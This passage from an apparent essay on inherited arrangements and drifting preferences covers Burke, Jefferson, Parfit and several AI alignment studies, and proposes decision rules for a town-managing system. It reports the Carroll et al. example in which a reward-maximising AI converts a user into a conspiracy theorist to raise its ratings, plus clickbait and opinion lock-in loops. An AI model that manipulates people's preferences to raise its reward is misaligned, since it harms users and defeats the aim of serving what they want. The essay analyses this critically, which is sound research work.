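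Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) contains both ideas. Its argument about evidence is that each person's reason is limited, while inherited arrangements contain what many generations learned by trial and error. Living people may want dry cellars without knowing that an odd-looking embankment keeps them dry. We should therefore be slow to pull down something that has served people tolerably well for ages, even if nobody can explain it. Burke also describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, which gives the dead a claim.

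How much an old arrangement can teach us depends on how easily people could have removed it. Suppose each generation removes a useless flood bank with probability 0.3 but a useful one with probability 0.05, because floods remind people what it is for. A useful bank is then 4.6 times as likely as a useless one to survive five generations. If banks are so hard to remove that people remove useless ones with probability only 0.06, the ratio is 1.05. Burke's argument about knowledge is therefore strongest for things that people could easily have changed and whose failures they would have noticed.

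Thomas Jefferson took the other side in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, arguing that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not ruin it for their successors. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that long. The strongest reason for this view is that the dead can't reconsider their wishes in light of new facts or bargain with the people who have to live with their decisions. Some of those wishes were also wrong, such as the ones written into many American deeds to bar sales to Black families.

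Madison replied that the living have a natural right only to the earth in its natural state, and that they take on a debt when they benefit from improvements the dead made. This is a good objection to the claim that we owe past builders nothing, but it doesn't establish what we owe. We could repay people who drained a marsh by keeping it drained, or by passing on something equally useful.

Philosophers have asked whether a person's past desires still matter once that person no longer has them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes desires that matter only while someone still has them from desires that don't depend on this. A family that builds a bakehouse may want it to stand only as long as somebody wants to bake, while a family that builds a chapel may want it to stand whatever their descendants believe. If the descendants lose interest in both, the bakehouse builders'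 wish no longer applies, but the chapel builders' wish still gives the descendants some reason to keep the chapel. We can rarely tell from a building which kind of wish its builders had.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Applying this to generations shows when an earlier generation's claim would change a decision. Suppose the living would gain 3 from replacing a wall, and its builders wanted it to stand with a strength of 4 on the same scale. If we give the builders a weight of $w$ and the living $1-w$, we keep the wall only if $4w>3(1-w)$, so $w$ must be above about 0.43. The value of $w$ can't be inferred from the wall. It is a moral choice, and the people it affects should be able to see and dispute it. We also have to set $w$ separately from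 the drift model, or we could give the builders extra weight simply because we misjudged how closely the living resemble them.

### When decisions change what people want

A system that alters a town also alters what people will want from it, because they get used to what they grow up with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal description of this problem, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). It extends the ordinary kind by letting the reward weights change along with the world:

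$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects how people judge an outcome, including their beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ can change $\theta$, so people may judge the same outcome differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single plan is best under all the reward functions that people could come to have.

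In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea, so he rates the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have, and find a fault in each.

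| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Allows any influence the person later approves of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them badly |
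| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change allowed to how their preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system can still push people away from it |
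| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which considers only plans that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, it picks a plan that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another.

An example they adapt from Parfit shows the fault in the initial reward. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves only his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once there, he rates every step at −10.

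Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It can rule out some kinds of influence, but it can also hide their harms. A recommender that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can predict that users will lose trust in it.

Carroll and colleagues think their model would adapt easily to a society whose values change. We can try this with the earlier tower example, in which people like towers with probability 0.8 if they grow up with one and 0.2 if they don't. A tower is worth +1 to people who like towers and −1 to people who don't. Nobody in the present generation likes them.

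Over three generations, the average real-time reward for building is −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the system builds a tower that nobody asked for. The total is −3 by the present generation's preferences and −2.2 by the preferences people would have had without the tower. ParetoUD does not build the tower because some people would object, but it would not demolish an existing tower as long as anybody might like it. It therefore favors the first builder over everybody who comes later.

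Carroll and colleagues reach these conclusions while assuming that we know everyone's reward functions and how they change, so better inference would not remove the difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their framework and agrees that we can't say what a system should aim for without deciding which of people's changing preferences count.

### Following values through nine centuries of text

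Most of the calculations above depend on a drift model, which can't be inferred from a single state. Dated writing is one possible source. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two versions of the language model Llama 3 for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. Each model answers a questionnaire and is scored on 19 dimensions, such as how far it avoids deception or values loyalty to a group.

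The experiments test an AI model that learns from these stand-ins on three tasks. In *Follow*, the model has to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century. In *Predict*, it has to match the values of later centuries before it sees them. In *Coevolve*, its answers also influence the stand-ins, and its score depends on how close the stand-ins' values stay to those of the real present and future centuries.

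The simplest method retrains the AI model on each century's preferences as they arrive. The others extrapolate from past centuries. If people rejected a statement in one century (−1) and accepted it in the next (+1), a straight line predicts +3 for the century after, which the method treats as a stronger preference. A more elaborate version fits a curve. The table shows each method's best score when combined with DPO, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

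| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolate a straight line | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extrapolate a curve | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation did not improve prediction here, but it did with RLHF, an older technique that first learns a separate model of people's preferences. The best Predict score with RLHF was 23.3 using retraining and 29.5 using extrapolation along a curve. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

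The scores are also hard to interpret because they measure similarity between models, and on some dimensions, such as basic moral foundations, the models for all nine centuries were very similar. An AI model that never changed might therefore score well too, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their models only partly reflect historical values. The collection is mostly in English, and a language model translated older passages into modern English before training. We shouldn't estimate a persistence rate from these models yet.

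*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The paper scores some models by whether they give the authentic answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A model trained on text up to 1930 succeeded on 24.9 percent of the writing questions, compared with 13.6 percent for a same-sized model trained on modern web pages. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial models, and none was fully convincing.

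Even a perfect model of old texts would be a poor guide to what most people wanted. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, which over-represents literate and well-connected groups. Surviving buildings have a similar bias.

Historical models also learn prejudice. A model in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on Polish text from before 1918, produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper when given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia. The paper argues that suppressing such output would reduce the model's value for historical research. That is a good reason to keep the prejudice in a record of the past, but it doesn't justify letting a system act on it.

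### Rules for a system that has to act

#### Preserve provisionally

When plausible histories imply different answers about whether people want a feature, the system should usually preserve it for a limited time. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that residents value an irreplaceable old orchard at 5 a year, and otherwise it makes them worse off by 1 a year. Its average value is −0.1 a year, which slightly favours felling it now. But if a survey could settle the question within a year, waiting would lose 0.1 on average and give a 15 percent chance of saving something worth 5 the following year, for an average net gain of 0.65. The system can be less cautious about a new shed, because anyone could rebuild it next week.

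The decision needs a review date, because a temporary measure stays in place if nobody revisits it. Jefferson's idea that laws should expire is useful here even to people who reject his view of the dead. The system should also make exceptions for features that are hurting somebody, because delay prolongs the harm.

#### Ask when the answer would change the action

In the wall example, asking residents whether to demolish the existing wall is pointless if demolition has no other benefit for them, because even those who dislike the wall would lose more by removing it than by keeping it.

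Asking about a second wall on the empty plot is different. If residents like walls with probability 0.53, the system's best choice without asking is to build nothing, which is worth 0. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can build when they like walls and gain 2, so asking is worth 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 on average. If the probability is 0.87, the system would build without asking, and asking adds only 0.38, by avoiding a mistake when residents dislike walls. The system should ask when this gain is greater than the trouble of asking.

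The answers also depend on whom the system asks and how. Tenants may fear that an improvement will raise their rent, and owners may speak for a street where they don't live. The system should describe the real alternatives and what each would cost, because the same person may answer "Do you like the wall?" and "Would you pay to remove it?" differently.

#### Do not treat survival as approval

A surviving feature should count as evidence only as far as living people's choices justify, which for the inherited wall is 1.13 to 1 rather than 19 to 1. The system also has to exclude its own influence. Suppose it protects a wall and then counts each year the wall survives as another decision by residents to keep it. Starting from even odds, after twenty years it would assign a 93 percent probability to residents liking the wall, even though they had made no such decisions.

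Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a similar loop between people and a language model that advises them. The adviser learns from people's opinions and repeats them, and people mistake the repetition for independent support. In their mathematical model, each person gives the adviser's view a weight of $\lambda_2$ relative to its stated certainty, and the adviser gives each person's view a weight of $\lambda_1$. With $N-1$ people and one adviser, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

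$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition assumes that nobody corrects for the repetition and leaves out fact-checking.

They also used a language model to simulate 100 people. On one topic, opinions that began in two camps were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new GPT versions came out, though in some cases it increased over time. The sudden drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a system and what they use it for, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

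A system that manages a town can at least avoid the simplest form of this loop by recording which features it has protected, repaired or advised people to keep, and by not treating the survival of those features as evidence of what residents want.
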